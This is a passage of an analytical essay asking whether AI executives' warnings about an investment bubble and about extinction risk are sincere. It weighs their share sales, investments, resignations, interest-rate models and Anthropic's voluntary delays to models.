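| Sundar Pichai, Google, November 2025 | The boom has "elements of irrationality" | Google bought about $10 billion of Anthropic stock a year later | Nasdaq up 11%, Anthropic up 36% since Google's purchase |
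| Masayoshi Son, SoftBank, December 2025 | There is no bubble | SoftBank had just sold its Nvidia shares and planned to put $22.5 billion more into OpenAI | Nasdaq up 7%, Nvidia down 16% since SoftBank's sale |
| Dario Amodei, Anthropic, December 2025 | Some rivals are taking reckless risks | Anthropic signed about $900 billion of commitments, and its founders sold $1.96 billion of stock | Anthropic up 36% since the founders' sale |
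| Alex Karp, Palantir, July 2026 | OpenAI and Anthropic charge customers in a harmful way | Karp kept selling Palantir shares every quarter, mostly to pay tax | Palantir 2% below its price at the end of 2025 |

The rise in the Nasdaq doesn't show that the warnings were wrong. Alan Greenspan, then head of the US central bank, asked about "irrational exuberance" in December 1996, when the index stood at about 1,300. Sixteen months later the index was about 40% higher, but the crash after the internet boom took it below 1,300.

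### Altman's dinner and OpenAI's staff sale

Altman made his remarks to reporters over dinner on August 14, 2025. He said both that investors were overexcited and that AI was the most important thing to happen in a very long time, according to TMTPost's *OpenAI's Sam Altman Warns of AI Bubble Amid Soaring Industry Investment* (2025). His example of excess was three-person startups raising hundreds of millions of dollars at valuations he called "insane" (Fortune, 2025). He also predicted that someone would lose a "phenomenal amount of money" and that OpenAI would spend trillions of dollars on data centers.

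EMSNow's *Is the AI bubble about to pop?*, a reprint of an Ars Technica article, pointed out that OpenAI was negotiating a sale of staff shares at a valuation of $500 billion, up from $300 billion a few months earlier. In October, the sale went through, and current and former employees received about $6.6 billion from outside investors. This kind of deal, called a secondary sale, brings in no money for the company but lets staff of an unlisted company turn some of their pay into cash.

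The example in Altman's bubble warning was about tiny startups. Investors still bought OpenAI employees' shares at a $500 billion valuation, so they evidently either didn't think he meant OpenAI or didn't agree with him. If he had meant that OpenAI was overpriced, the warning would have been a strong statement against interest, because it could have lowered the price his employees were about to get. It would have cost him less than them, though, since he held no OpenAI stock.

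The staff sale doesn't contradict the warning. Employees who think investors are overexcited have a good reason to sell, and those who disagree may still need the money, for example to buy a house. With hindsight, those who sold did so too early, since investors valued OpenAI at $852 billion in March 2026, including $122 billion of new money.

Anthropic did much the same thing in early 2026, letting current and former staff with at least a year's service sell $5 billion to $6 billion of shares at a valuation of about $350 billion, according to Outlook Business' *Anthropic Opens $5–6Bn Employee Share Sale at $350Bn Valuation*. Stripe and SpaceX have run similar sales. Large private technology companies do this whatever their leaders think of the market, so a staff sale is little evidence of those leaders' views.

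### Why SoftBank and Thiel's fund left Nvidia

SoftBank sold all 32.1 million of its Nvidia shares in October 2025 for $5.83 billion, or about $182 each. A week after SoftBank disclosed the sale, news broke that Thiel Macro, Palantir chairman Peter Thiel's hedge fund, had also sold its whole Nvidia stake. Common Dreams' *Warnings of AI Bubble Grow Louder as Big Investors Dump Nvidia Stock* (2025) presented the two sales as signs that the AI boom might be over.

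SoftBank gave a different reason. Its finance chief, Yoshimitsu Goto, said the company needed to sell assets because it had to invest more than $30 billion in OpenAI that year. He added that the decision had "nothing to do with Nvidia itself" (Smith, 2025, *Softbank dumps its entire Nvidia portfolio worth $5.8 billion*). According to Quartz, Son told a forum in Tokyo on December 1 that he had cried over the sale and would have kept every share if he had had more money.

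SoftBank's other transactions support this account, because a company that secretly thought AI was overpriced would not have borrowed so much to buy more of it. SoftBank sold $9.17 billion of shares in the phone company T-Mobile between June and September, expanded a loan secured on its shares in the chip designer Arm from $13.5 billion to $20 billion, and arranged $8.5 billion of short-term loans for the OpenAI investment. David Gibson, an analyst at MST Financial, estimated that SoftBank had committed about $113 billion but could fund only $58.5 billion.

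Selling $5.8 billion of Nvidia stock to help pay for OpenAI stock would have made sense even if Nvidia's shares were likely to rise. SoftBank had agreed in March to buy the OpenAI stock at a valuation of $300 billion, and by October other investors were buying at $500 billion. The $22.5 billion SoftBank still owed would therefore buy stock worth about $37.5 billion at the newer price. But the $15 billion gain was only on paper, and it depended on a price set by the investors whom Altman had called overexcited.

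Price may still have played a part. Ren (2025), in *The Nasdaq Whale's Nvidia Sale Smells Desperate*, noted that SoftBank had been buying Nvidia shares as recently as the first quarter of 2025. Nvidia had since become more expensive, at 42 times its yearly earnings, up from about 35 a year before. SoftBank also borrowed against its Arm shares but sold its Nvidia shares outright. Borrowing let SoftBank keep any future gains on Arm, so this is weak evidence that Son expected more from Arm than from Nvidia, although he also had reason to keep control of Arm, which SoftBank mostly owns.

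The sale can look clever or foolish depending on the later share price. At Nvidia's close on December 2, 2026, the 32.1 million shares would have been worth $4.9 billion, about $1 billion less than SoftBank got for them. Three months earlier, at $230 a share, they would have been worth $7.4 billion. SoftBank had sold another Nvidia stake in 2019 for $3.6 billion. By Smith's account, those shares would have been worth more than $150 billion by November 2025.

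Son argued that there was no bubble because AI could eventually produce 10% of the world's economic output, which would repay even trillions of dollars of investment, Saifutdinova reported for the news site Oninvest. He said that people who talked about a bubble were "not smart enough". Ten percent of world output would be nearly $12 trillion a year, but Son's argument leaves out how much of the gain would reach shareholders and when. At an interest rate of 10%, a dollar of profit that arrives in fifteen years is worth about 24 cents today.

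Son had a strong incentive to say this, because gains on OpenAI had provided most of SoftBank's profit in the latest quarter. His statement is therefore very weak evidence of what he believes. His purchases are stronger evidence, since SoftBank put far more into OpenAI than it took out of Nvidia and so increased its total investment in AI.

Much less is known about Thiel's exit. The news came from the quarterly report that large funds file on their US-listed holdings. These reports don't have to include short sales (bets that a share will fall), stakes in private companies, or the reasons for any trade, so the filing can't show whether Thiel Macro had lost confidence in AI or only in Nvidia.

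### Palantir's many sellers and one large buyer

Thiel's later purchase of Palantir shares makes the first explanation less likely. Scott (2026) reported in *Palantir (NASDAQ* that Thiel bought 850,100 shares for $122.3 million on November 20, 2026. Palantir was then trading at 204 times yearly earnings, a far higher multiple than Nvidia's when Thiel Macro sold.

Thiel bought at about $143 to $145 a share under a 10b5-1 plan he had adopted in August. Palantir closed that day at its lowest price since August 3, which suggests that he had left instructions to buy if the price fell to a certain level. If so, the trade is evidence that in August he thought Palantir would be worth more than about $145. The law on insiders' quick profits also discourages him from selling within six months. On December 1 the shares traded at about $175, 22% above what he had paid.

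Other Palantir insiders have mostly sold. Between January 2025 and November 24, 2026, the company's insiders sold $2.1 billion of stock and bought $123.4 million, nearly all of it Thiel's purchase, according to Insidervault's *PLTR insider trading* (2026). The largest sellers were co-founder Stephen Cohen ($647.9 million), Karp ($505.0 million) and chief technology officer Shyam Sankar ($446.7 million). Thiel had sold $289.7 million earlier in the period.

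Karp's figure greatly overstates what he chose to sell. According to Ehsan's (2026) review of his filings in *Alex Karp Wants to Sell $100 Million of Palantir Stock*, Karp received 975,000 shares in August 2026, and an automatic sale of 402,348 covered the tax. He sold another 90,000 under a plan he had adopted in March. Tax therefore accounted for about 82% of the shares sold.

The $100 million in Ehsan's headline came from two notices that Karp filed on November 20, after Palantir had fallen 6.6% in a day. Such notices give only the maximum that someone may sell. A year earlier, Karp had given notice that he might sell 585,000 shares and sold 404,889.

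Sankar has sold more by choice. Ehsan lists three recent sales under plans, worth about $113 million in total. On December 1, Sankar sold another 115,320 shares, about 3% of those he held directly or through a family trust, for $20.2 million under a plan from August 10. Thiel also made a plan in August, but his was to buy, which is a good reason not to treat "Palantir insiders" as having a single opinion.

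None of these people matched a bubble warning with a bet on falling prices, but Michael Burry, the investor who became famous for betting against the US housing market before 2008, did. In late 2025 he disclosed bets against Nvidia and Palantir. Someone who thought those shares were cheap would have expected to lose money this way, so the bets are much better evidence of his opinion than a sale by an executive who is paid in stock.

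### The founders' $2 billion in Anthropic's offering

Anthropic's seven founders sold $1.96 billion of stock in its IPO, and no other existing holders sold any. The founders' shares were only 2.1% of the stock sold in the offering, and the company sold the rest. The founders could probably have sold more. A week before the pricing, Anthropic had orders for several times the shares on offer (Dina 2026, *Anthropic IPO*).

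When Tangermann wrote that the founders seemed to have seen the writing on the wall, the shares had fallen below the $83 the founders received, and they lost another 8% that day. By the morning of December 2 the price was $112.71, according to 24/7 Wall St.'s *Anthropic Surges 5.7% Intraday, Outpacing Its Own Supply Chain* (2026). At that price, each founder would have had about $100 million more by waiting. Neither price shows what the founders believed on November 18, so a judgment that reverses within eight days because the stock moved was not about their beliefs.

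Some early investors tried to sell outside the offering. Dina reports that the broker JonesTrading was marketing a block of up to $500 million at a fee of 3% to 5% on top of the IPO price. Anthropic said it doesn't recognize transfers it hasn't approved. The $1.96 billion therefore undercounts what existing holders wanted to sell.

### How a leader can warn and still spend

Many warnings are about other companies. Altman's was about tiny startups. At the December 2025 conference where he described his "cone of uncertainty", Amodei also said that some rivals were taking too much risk. Sebastian Siemiatkowski, chief executive of the payments company Klarna, told the Financial Times in November 2025 that OpenAI could be very successful but that the size of the investments in data centers made him very nervous. Klarna uses AI and doesn't build data centers, so a glut of them would probably lower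 its costs.

A leader can believe that the market as a whole is overpriced and that their own company is underpriced. Suppose investors value ten AI companies at $200 billion each, and one will end up worth $1 trillion while the others end up worth nothing. Investors are then valuing the group at $2 trillion when it will be worth only $1 trillion, which is a bubble. A leader who gives their own company a 30% chance of winning values it at $300 billion, and so has good reason to keep investing in it. All ten leaders could sincerely think this way, but at most three could be right, because the ten chances must add up to 100%.

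Heavy losses and lasting value can also come from the same technology. Pichai told the BBC that the internet had clearly drawn a lot of excess investment, but that nobody would now question whether it was profound. Amazon's shares fell by more than 90% after the dot-com peak and took about ten years to recover, while online shopping kept growing. Pichai's warning is more persuasive than most because he said that no company, including his own, would be immune if a bubble burst. Google's purchase of Anthropic stock a year later fits his view that AI will matter as much as the internet did. It also means he didn't think $83 was absurd, or that he had other reasons to support a large customer.

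Some leaders gain if a warning frightens investors away from their rivals. OpenAI had agreed a funding round of up to $40 billion in March 2025, so it could have withstood a downturn that would have stopped a three-person startup from hiring away its researchers. Karp has a similar motive, because Palantir competes with OpenAI and Anthropic for corporate budgets. *Palantir-CEO Karp rechnet mit KI ab* (Voss, 2026) reports that he compared the two companies' practice of charging by the token, a small chunk of text, with a wealth tax and accused them of taking customers' know-how.

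This motive has limits, because investors' fear is hard to confine to particular companies. Nvidia, Palantir and Anthropic all fell in the sell-off of November 2026. A company that will soon need billions of dollars from investors takes a risk by telling them they are overexcited.

### Hypocrisy, or cover against later blame

Critics find these explanations too generous. Brady (2025), in *What CEOs are saying about the alleged AI bubble*, compared Altman's warning with his plans to keep investing. The Ars Technica headline ended with "Sam Altman is prepared either way", which comes close to the charge that he was covering himself. He named no company, price or date, so no outcome could prove him wrong. He can cite the warning if the market crashes, and nobody will hold it against him if it doesn't.

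Leaders who warn of a bubble are less open to a charge of hypocrisy when they keep spending than when they sell shares. A leader who warns and then sells is passing an expected loss to the buyers. But the warning at least gives those buyers a chance to reconsider, and a leader who planned to exploit them would do better to keep quiet. It would be more damaging if a leader were optimistic in public while predicting a crash in private.

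The suspicion of cover is harder to dismiss, partly because it doesn't require insincerity. Altman may have believed every word and also liked the idea of being on record. Several things could help outsiders tell which motive mattered more:

- **Who in OpenAI sold.** If OpenAI lists in 2027, the staff sale of October 2025 will fall within the three years of insider transactions that its S-1 must cover. If senior executives sold as much as the rules allowed while junior staff held on, they probably thought OpenAI was overpriced too.
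- **What the buyers heard.** If OpenAI gave the buyers of staff shares the same warning that Altman gave reporters, he was risking something by it. Letters or emails from the sale could show this if a lawsuit brings them out.
- **When the warnings come.** A leader who wants to starve rivals of money should speak up when they are raising it and go quiet when their own company is. Altman's remark about hardware suppliers came on November 16, 2026, two days before Anthropic priced its IPO, which fits that motive. His August 2025 remark came during OpenAI's own share sale, which doesn't. The clearest test will be whether he repeats the warning in the weeks before OpenAI's listing.
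- **What the company does to prepare.** A leader who expects a crash should want contracts with exit clauses, more cash and less debt. The spending target that OpenAI gave investors in February 2026 was well below the commitments that Altman had announced three months earlier. The two figures cover different periods, and reluctant lenders could have forced the change, but someone who believed the warning would have moved in that direction.

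For Anthropic, the best evidence will come in 2027. Tangermann reports that the founders can sell up to 29% of their holdings after the company publishes its first-quarter results. Dario Amodei's share of that would be worth about $5.7 billion at the IPO price, or 20 times what he sold in November 2026. If he sold the full 29% as soon as he could, a wish for a round sum of cash would be unlikely to explain it, though his pledge to give away most of his fortune still might.

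## Does building AI contradict warning about it?

A leader who calls the market a bubble and keeps spending is risking shareholders' money, but one who says AI could kill everyone and keeps building it seems to be risking everybody's life. Many people therefore conclude that the leader can't mean the warning.

That argument reached a wide audience in September 2026. Jacob Coxon, who had trained models for three years at OpenAI and then Anthropic, resigned from Anthropic on September 8 and accused both companies of "gambling with our lives". He wrote on X that the people building AI "earnestly believe" it could kill everyone by the end of the decade. The post had over 150 million views within two days, according to Fortune (2026). Evan Hubinger replied that Coxon was correct, and in that reply he put the risk of extinction within a decade above 10%.

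### Three explanations for the warnings

The warnings may be advertising, since investors pay for powerful technology and a product that could end the world must be extraordinarily powerful. Axios' *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans* (2026) reported that after Coxon's post, critics accused Anthropic and OpenAI of trying to raise their valuations this way. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who themselves expect superintelligent AI to kill everyone, suspect in If Anyone Builds It's *Making Sense of the Death Race*, an essay that accompanies their book, that around 2015 talented executives could attract tens of millions of dollars by calling AI a threat to the world, because some funders believed it more sincerely than the executives did.

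Another explanation for the warnings is that the companies want rules that burden their rivals, since a large company can pay for lawyers and safety tests that a startup can't afford. Yann LeCun, a pioneer of modern AI who long worked at Meta, has been one of the loudest advocates of this view. In *How “existential risk” became the AI industry’s most successful strategy*, Kayser-Bril (2026) argues instead that the companies want to distract regulators from present harms such as discrimination and deepfakes. He points out that open letters about AI's dangers appeared in the spring of 2023, while the European Union was negotiating its AI Act. That September the president of the European Commission, Ursula von der Leyen, repeated the warning about extinction and praised the voluntary rules that US companies had designed. A few months later, he writes, she pushed to weaken much of the law.

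The last explanation is that the leaders who warn about AI are sincere and think others would build it anyway. The AI researcher David Krueger defended this view in testimony to Canadian parliamentarians, published by openparliament.ca. He said the worries were decades old, and that the chief executives were desperate for something to defuse the race but didn't believe anything could. He also thought that some of them exaggerated to promote their products and wanted to make a lot of money, so the explanations can overlap.

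Each explanation leads an observer to expect something different:

| What to check | Advertising | Rules that burden rivals | Sincere, but in a race |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who warns | Whoever sells the most AI | Large companies more than small ones | People who were already worried |
| Before they had a company | No warnings | No warnings | Warnings |
| As the company grows | Louder, especially before raising money | Louder while lawmakers write rules | Softer, as investors and lawyers object |
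| In private | Calmer than in public | Calm, except with officials | At least as worried |
| Binding rules for everyone | Oppose | Support if rivals suffer more | Support |

### Who warns, and when they started

Obsolete's *Is the AI Doomsday Narrative the Product of a Big Tech Conspiracy?* collected technology leaders' statements about AI up to December 2024. Executives at OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind had all said that AI could cause human extinction. Nine of the ten most valuable companies were technology firms, but among the current leaders of the big ones, only Elon Musk had explicitly said that AI could cause extinction. Microsoft's Satya Nadella was "not at all worried" about human-level AI, and Jeff Bezos, Amazon's chairman, called the fear of an AI overlord "overhyped". Jensen Huang compared AI to a microwave oven, though he had more to gain than almost anyone from spreading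 fear if fear sold AI. Nvidia's value had risen from $421 billion to $3.4 trillion in the two years after ChatGPT appeared.

When Mark Zuckerberg, who runs Meta, first met Musk in 2014, he asked him to tone down his warnings about AI. According to Cade Metz's book *Genius Makers*, Zuckerberg didn't want lawmakers to think that companies like Facebook would do harm. So at least one large company's leader thought that alarm was bad for business, though observers disagree about whether AI leaders gain or lose by warning.

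This pattern is strong evidence against an industry-wide scheme, but weak evidence against a sales pitch by a few startups. Microsoft and Nvidia had profitable products, while OpenAI and Anthropic needed investors to pay for technology that didn't exist yet, and a dramatic story may have helped persuade them.

Statements from before the companies existed should be more informative. In February 2015, nearly a year before OpenAI's founding, Sam Altman wrote that superhuman machine intelligence was "probably the greatest threat to the continued existence of humanity". Although he seemed to have nothing to sell, the post may have helped him win over Musk, who had already called AI potentially more dangerous than nuclear weapons and became one of OpenAI's first backers that December. Krueger's point that researchers had worried for decades is stronger, since most of them had no company to promote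 and no prospect of a rich funder.

### How the message changed

Altman's warnings became milder as OpenAI grew. In November 2023 he said he didn't think humanity would go extinct, and in a September 2024 essay the only downside he specified was upheaval in the labor market. OpenAI raised $6.6 billion the following month. If he was using talk of extinction to attract investors, he left it out when it would have been most useful. In October 2024 Dario Amodei published a long essay about how good the future could be, partly to answer his reputation as a "doomer". Both men may have changed their minds, as Obsolete acknowledges, but neither made stronger warnings as investment grew.

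The alarm then returned in the days before Coxon's post, when Altman and other OpenAI leaders said that AI was entering a scary, uncontrollable phase and Amodei called for slowing the improvement of models. These warnings could have been sincere if new abilities frightened them, and by then AI agents could hack and help with AI research far better than a year earlier. They could also have been advertising, because Anthropic was about to list its shares. The softer language of 2024 is a better test, because a worried executive under commercial pressure would have been quieter then, while an advertiser would have been louder.

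The companies' record on regulation is mixed. In 2024 California's legislature passed SB 1047, which would have imposed safety duties on developers of AI models that cost more than $100 million to train. Google, OpenAI and Meta opposed it, and Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it. Musk supported the bill, and after it was amended Anthropic said its benefits probably outweighed its costs. The bill would have put little burden on small rivals, so Musk's and Anthropic's support is hard to explain as an attempt to crush startups. OpenAI's opposition counts against the sincerity of its earlier warnings, though a sincere company might still have opposed a state law that did little to bind its Chinese competitors.

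OpenAI's position fits Kayser-Bril's theory well, because a company that wanted only to distract regulators would talk about extinction and fight binding rules. His European example fits less well, because the final AI Act placed duties on the makers of the most capable general-purpose models that were not in the Commission's 2021 draft. The attention to extreme risks seems to have brought those companies more regulation in Europe, even if lawmakers weakened other parts of the law.

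Leaders' private statements would be the best evidence, but outsiders get them only secondhand. Coxon wrote that many executives use sensible-sounding language with the press and express fear in private. Samuel Marks, who leads research at Anthropic on supervising powerful AI, added, "In general, the more senior the employee, the more concerned they are." Senior employees also tend to own more stock, so a skeptic could cite the same pattern as evidence of marketing. An employee of another leading company told Obsolete's author that they had discussed the subject with "basically everyone relevant" in very private settings, and that the concern was usually genuine. People seem to have little reason to keep up a sales pitch among themselves.

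### The reaction weeks before Anthropic's listing

Lichtenberg (2026) pointed out in *Why did this AI doomer moment break the internet* that Coxon's message was not new. According to Axios, it was explosive because Hubinger, a senior employee who had not resigned, agreed with it. Most people who didn't take his reply for marketing saw it as a disastrous gaffe.

Hubinger's reply is unlikely to be marketing because it contains an admission that customers and regulators could hold against Anthropic. He wrote that he believed the company was trying its best, but that "we do not yet have a plan to solve alignment for superintelligence". An advertiser would say that AI is terrifying in other companies' hands and safe in its own. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) also reported that Coxon had left before any of his Anthropic stock vested, though he still owned shares in OpenAI.

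In response, the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus called for a boycott of Anthropic's and OpenAI's consumer products, and Senator Bernie Sanders, who had proposed a ban on superintelligence, invited senators to a briefing on AI's dangers. Newport, in *Anthropic Just Threatened to Kill Billions of People. This Is Not Okay*, was angry for a different reason from most skeptics. He doubts that systems like today's AI agents can cause extinction on their own, but he thinks the people warning of it are sincere. He blames an ideology of technological salvation, and argues that the companies could stop developing long-running, unsupervised agents with hacking tools with almost no loss of projected revenue. That claim is doubtful, because customers pay for agents that can work alone for hours.

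Despite the talk of extinction, investors in Anthropic's November offering paid more per share than the company had expected to charge. Such talk therefore costs an AI company less than one might think, which makes it weaker evidence of sincerity. This doesn't mean the talk raised the price, since Anthropic's quarterly sales had grown about twelvefold in a year, which would have attracted buyers anyway.

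### How a worried leader can decide to build

Suppose a leader thinks there is a 20% chance that AI will cause a catastrophe if they stay out of the industry, but an 18% chance if they join, because their company would be more careful than its rivals. Such a leader should join even if they gain nothing personally. If the catastrophe is extinction, lowering the chance by two percentage points would save about 160 million of the 8 billion people alive, in expectation.

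Another leader also starts at 20% but thinks that joining would speed up the race and raise the chance to 21%. The extra point is equivalent to 80 million deaths. This leader also joins if the money, influence and excitement matter more to them than the added risk.

Both decisions follow the same rule. Let *d* be the change in risk that the leader expects from joining, *C* how bad they consider the catastrophe, and *G* the value they put on their private gain, allowing for the chance that they won't live to enjoy it. The leader joins if

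G > d × C

The 20% doesn't appear because *d* measures only the change in risk, which is one point whether the risk rises from 5% to 6% or from 60% to 61%. A higher level of risk makes the private gain a little less attractive, because the leader is less likely to enjoy it, but doesn't otherwise affect the decision. Joining therefore shows that the leader thinks the gain outweighs the change in risk, but it shows almost nothing about how high they think the risk is.

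Musk has given a reason that fits neither leader exactly. In June 2025 he said he had been reluctant to work on AI and humanoid robots until he realized the technology was coming with or without him, and that he would rather be "a participant" than "a spectator". This implies that *d* is about zero, in which case any private gain is enough reason to take part. A few people instead have a low *C*. By several accounts, the Google co-founder Larry Page has dismissed efforts to prevent AI from replacing humanity as "speciesist".

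The rule also explains how leaders can all end up with an outcome none of them wants. Suppose five leaders each think their own company adds one point of risk, and each values the private gain at two points. Each builds, because the gain exceeds the risk they add. Together they add five points, so all five would be better off if none had built. They should all welcome a law that stops everyone, although none will stop alone. It is therefore consistent to build AI, warn about it and ask for binding limits. In September 2026, Axios reporters described the AI companies as going full speed ahead while practically begging for regulation or a global pause.

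Critics of this reasoning mostly dispute the claim that joining lowers the risk. OpenAI began partly as a counterweight to Google, former OpenAI staff founded Anthropic, and Musk started xAI after leaving OpenAI's board. Each founder could argue that a more careful competitor would help, but each new company also gave the others a reason to hurry. A founder with billions of dollars at stake has a strong motive to believe that their company is the one that lowers the risk. Stanciuc (2026), in *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives*, reports Coxon's explanation that researchers see the hazard and carry on because a rival would move faster. Coxon also told Axios that "excessive paranoia" about OpenAI and China sometimes helps justify pushing ahead.

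Yudkowsky and Soares doubt that most builders have thought it through so carefully. They note that the companies now cite China as a reason to race but did not when OpenAI began. They also find the builders' calm hard to explain. Engineers aim for less than a 1 in 100,000 chance that a bridge will seriously fail in fifty years, whereas Amodei has described his 10% to 25% risk of catastrophe as a 75% to 90% chance that everything goes fine. They guess that many builders accept the arguments in the abstract without really expecting to die. If so, the builders' warnings may be sincere and still have little influence on what they do.

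### Why nobody can profit from being right about extinction

Leaders' personal finances can't settle the question, because shares and cash would both be worthless after human extinction. Ordinary saving is just as uninformative. Suppose an engineer thinks there is a 25% chance that humanity will die out before they retire. Ignoring interest, a dollar in their pension is then worth about 75 cents to them. But if their employer matches every dollar, each dollar they contribute is worth about $1.50, so they should contribute as much as a colleague who sees no danger.

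Owning AI shares can make sense even for people who fear AI. In *Hedging the Singularity* (Chen, 2026), households buy AI stocks as insurance against an explosion in AI progress that would leave them worse off. If that explosion has a 0.5% chance of happening each year and carries no risk of extinction, AI stocks sell for about 15.5 times their yearly dividends and other stocks for about 11. A high risk of extinction shrinks this gap, because the insurance is useless to households that don't survive.

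Anyone who wants to bet on extinction has to receive the money first. In 2017 the economist Bryan Caplan paid Yudkowsky $100, and Yudkowsky will owe him $200, adjusted for inflation, if AI hasn't ended the world by the start of 2030. The bet is a loan that the borrower repays only if humanity survives. If enough people thought like Yudkowsky, they would want to borrow and spend, and interest rates would rise.

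### What interest rates might reveal

Chow, Halperin and Mazlish made this argument about the whole economy in January 2023. People who expect to die soon have little reason to save, and so do people who expect AI to make them far richer, since an extra dollar will matter less to them later. Either belief should push up real (inflation-adjusted) interest rates.

Their paper that November, *Transformative AI, existential risk, and asset pricing* (2023), uses a standard formula:

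r = ρ + g/σ

Here r is the real interest rate, ρ is how impatient people are, g is yearly consumption growth, and σ measures how willing people are to shift spending between years. If ρ is 1% and σ is 1, growth of 1% a year gives an interest rate of 2%. Growth of 30% a year, which they use to define AI that transforms the economy and does what people want, would give 31%.

The yearly risk of extinction adds to ρ. Hubinger's 10% over a decade is about 1% a year, so if every saver agreed with him, the 2% rate would rise to about 3%. If savers instead expected a 25% risk over a decade, or about 2.8% a year, the rate would rise to about 5%.

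When Chow and colleagues first wrote, real rates on 30- to 50-year bonds were low, so they concluded that either transformative AI was unlikely for decades or investors were badly underestimating it.

The evidence linking real interest rates to expected growth is fairly good. Across countries with inflation-protected bonds, real rates rose by about half a percentage point on average when forecasters raised their long-term growth expectations by one point. But growth forecasts explained only a small part of the movement in rates. For the link with the risk of death, Chow and colleagues rely mostly on studies of individuals. In Malawi, people saved more after a new AIDS treatment lengthened their lives. Americans who learned early that they carried the gene for Huntington's disease, which shortens life to around 60 years, were 30 percentage points less likely to finish college. Evidence on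 whole populations facing a shared danger is much thinner.

One objection is that nobody has a reason to correct the market. A trader who knows that a company is about to fail can get rich by selling its shares. A commenter replying to Chow and colleagues on LessWrong pointed out that no analyst gets paid to find out whether the chance of doom is 1% or 10%. Traders could bet on rising interest rates, but they would profit only if other investors became frightened while there was still time to spend the winnings.

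Other objections concern growth. Marginal Revolution's *Will transformative AI raise interest rates?* (2025) notes that economic growth comes in different kinds, so its effect on rates is unclear. In a model by Caleb Maresca of New York University, whose summary is reprinted in Marginal Revolution's *AGI Could Lower Interest Rates* (2026), AI automates most work and growth rises from 2% to 11%, yet the safe interest rate falls to nearly zero. In models like this, AI enriches people who own shares, while others fear for their wages and put their savings in safe bonds. Maresca's earlier paper, *Strategic Wealth Accumulation Under Transformative AI Expectations* (2025), found that people might save more to secure a share of future wealth, but that rates would still rise. These arguments leave the link between extinction risk and interest rates mostly intact, because safe bonds wouldn't benefit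 savers who died.

Later studies of how interest rates respond to AI news did not find what the theory suggested. *Do Markets Believe in Transformative AI?* (Andrews and Farboodi, 2026) examined US government bonds around 30 major model releases between November 2022 and December 2025. Long-term yields fell, by more than 0.1 percentage points on average for some bonds, and stayed lower for about six weeks. The falls came mainly around the 17 releases after which forecasters expected advanced AI sooner.

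In a simple model, these falls mean that investors came to expect slower growth, thought an extreme outcome less likely, or both. The model can't separate hopes of paradise from fears of extinction because money stops mattering either way, as Andrews and Farboodi (2025) explain in *Pricing Transformative AI*. If the change were entirely about extreme outcomes, each release would have cut investors' yearly probability of one by about 0.1 percentage points, or 2.9 points over all 30 releases. That total is more than the yearly risk implied by a 25% chance of doom in a decade. Investors would have had to start out more frightened than Amodei and then become less so as the models improved, which is hard to believe. Andrews and Farboodi also consider other explanations, including Maresca's.

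Real rates have risen since Chow and colleagues first wrote, but probably not because of AI fears. In *Can Fiscal, AI, or Monetary News Explain the Rise in r*?*, Christensen and Rudebusch (2026) estimate that the long-run US rate has risen about one percentage point since 2020, roughly the rise that would occur if everyone agreed with Hubinger. But their estimates of that rate fell by a total of 0.23 to 0.35 points in the three-day periods around 26 AI releases.

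In August 2026 the real yield on 30-year inflation-protected US bonds reached 2.973%, half a percentage point higher than in February. If fear of extinction had caused the whole increase, investors would have raised their estimate of the chance that humanity dies out within thirty years by about 14 percentage points. Tipswatch's *30-year TIPS reopening gets real yield of 2.973%* (2026) attributes the increase mainly to inflation from the war in Iran and to heavy borrowing by governments and companies.

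Interest rates reflect what savers as a whole expect, so they don't show what AI leaders believe. Anthropic's employees held stock worth less than 1% of the roughly $30 trillion of US government bonds. Even if all those employees were certain the world was ending and spent everything they had, bond yields would hardly move.

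## Safety measures, resignations and legal disclosures that carry a cost

Bond yields and share sales provide almost no evidence of whether an AI leader fears catastrophe. Better evidence comes from choices that would make little sense without that fear, such as delaying a profitable model or giving up stock to speak freely. The four tests for a costly act, including whose money is at stake and who can see the act, apply here too.

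### Anthropic's delay

In his essay of November 30, 2026, Amodei called Anthropic's latest safety steps a "demonstration of our belief" in the rules he wants Congress to pass, in effect offering them as a costly signal. Parekh lists the steps and notes that Amodei calls them experiments, not permanent commitments.

| Step | What Anthropic gives up | How it could end |
|---|---|---|
| Pretraining of the next model moves from November to January or later | At least six weeks | Anthropic decides in January that the model's security and alignment are good enough |
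| No use of a new frontier model for capabilities research in its first 14 days | Two weeks of help from its best model, each time | Anthropic drops the experiment |
| Staff move from building models to safety and security | The work of dozens of people, and soon of more than 100 others | Anthropic moves them back |
| No general release of new frontier models for now | Sales of those models | Anthropic judges that its misuse filters have improved |

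Amodei called a six-week delay very substantial because the leading US companies are rarely more than a few months apart. As a rough calculation, suppose the next model would raise Anthropic's revenue by 10%, which is an invented figure. At the third-quarter pace of about $67 billion a year, a six-week delay would then cost about $0.8 billion in revenue. Amodei owns a little under 2% of the company, so his share would be about $14 million, or less than 0.1% of the value of his stake. The cost would be much higher if customers left for a rival and never came back.

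Lifland and his colleagues at the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, estimate that the delay postpones dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days, though they think their model slightly understates the effect. Anthropic is still doing research during the delay and will presumably use what it learns in the later model. But Amodei's main reason for the delay was to protect the model from theft and improve its alignment, and the estimate doesn't measure either.

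The 14-day wait has a larger effect in the same model. If Anthropic kept to it throughout a rapid acceleration in AI progress, Lifland's group expects it to delay the full automation of AI research by about two weeks and the automation of nearly all white-collar work by about four. Gould and Bostock (2026) calculate in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days* that a 14-day wait would delay superintelligence by 37 days. The effect is modest because researchers can keep working with the previous AI model, which is only slightly worse. Gould and Bostock used the AI Futures Project's model, so their result doesn't independently confirm Lifland's.

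Thirty-seven days is very little compared with the extra year or two that Amodei argued in September could greatly reduce the risk. Olle Häggström, who had called for a full stop, had compared Amodei's September plan to slowing a car from 90 to 50 kilometers an hour in thick fog near the Grand Canyon. After the November essay, Häggström (2026) wrote in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier* that he should have said 85 instead of 50.

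Amodei wants the law to require every frontier company to wait 60 to 90 days, but Anthropic will wait only 14 days on its own. This is consistent with a leader who is sincerely worried but afraid of losing the race, and also with one who wants a reputation for caution without giving up much. The longer wait is a better guide to what Amodei would accept if his rivals had to accept it too, but he gives up little by asking for it until a legislature enacts it.

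### When investors reward caution

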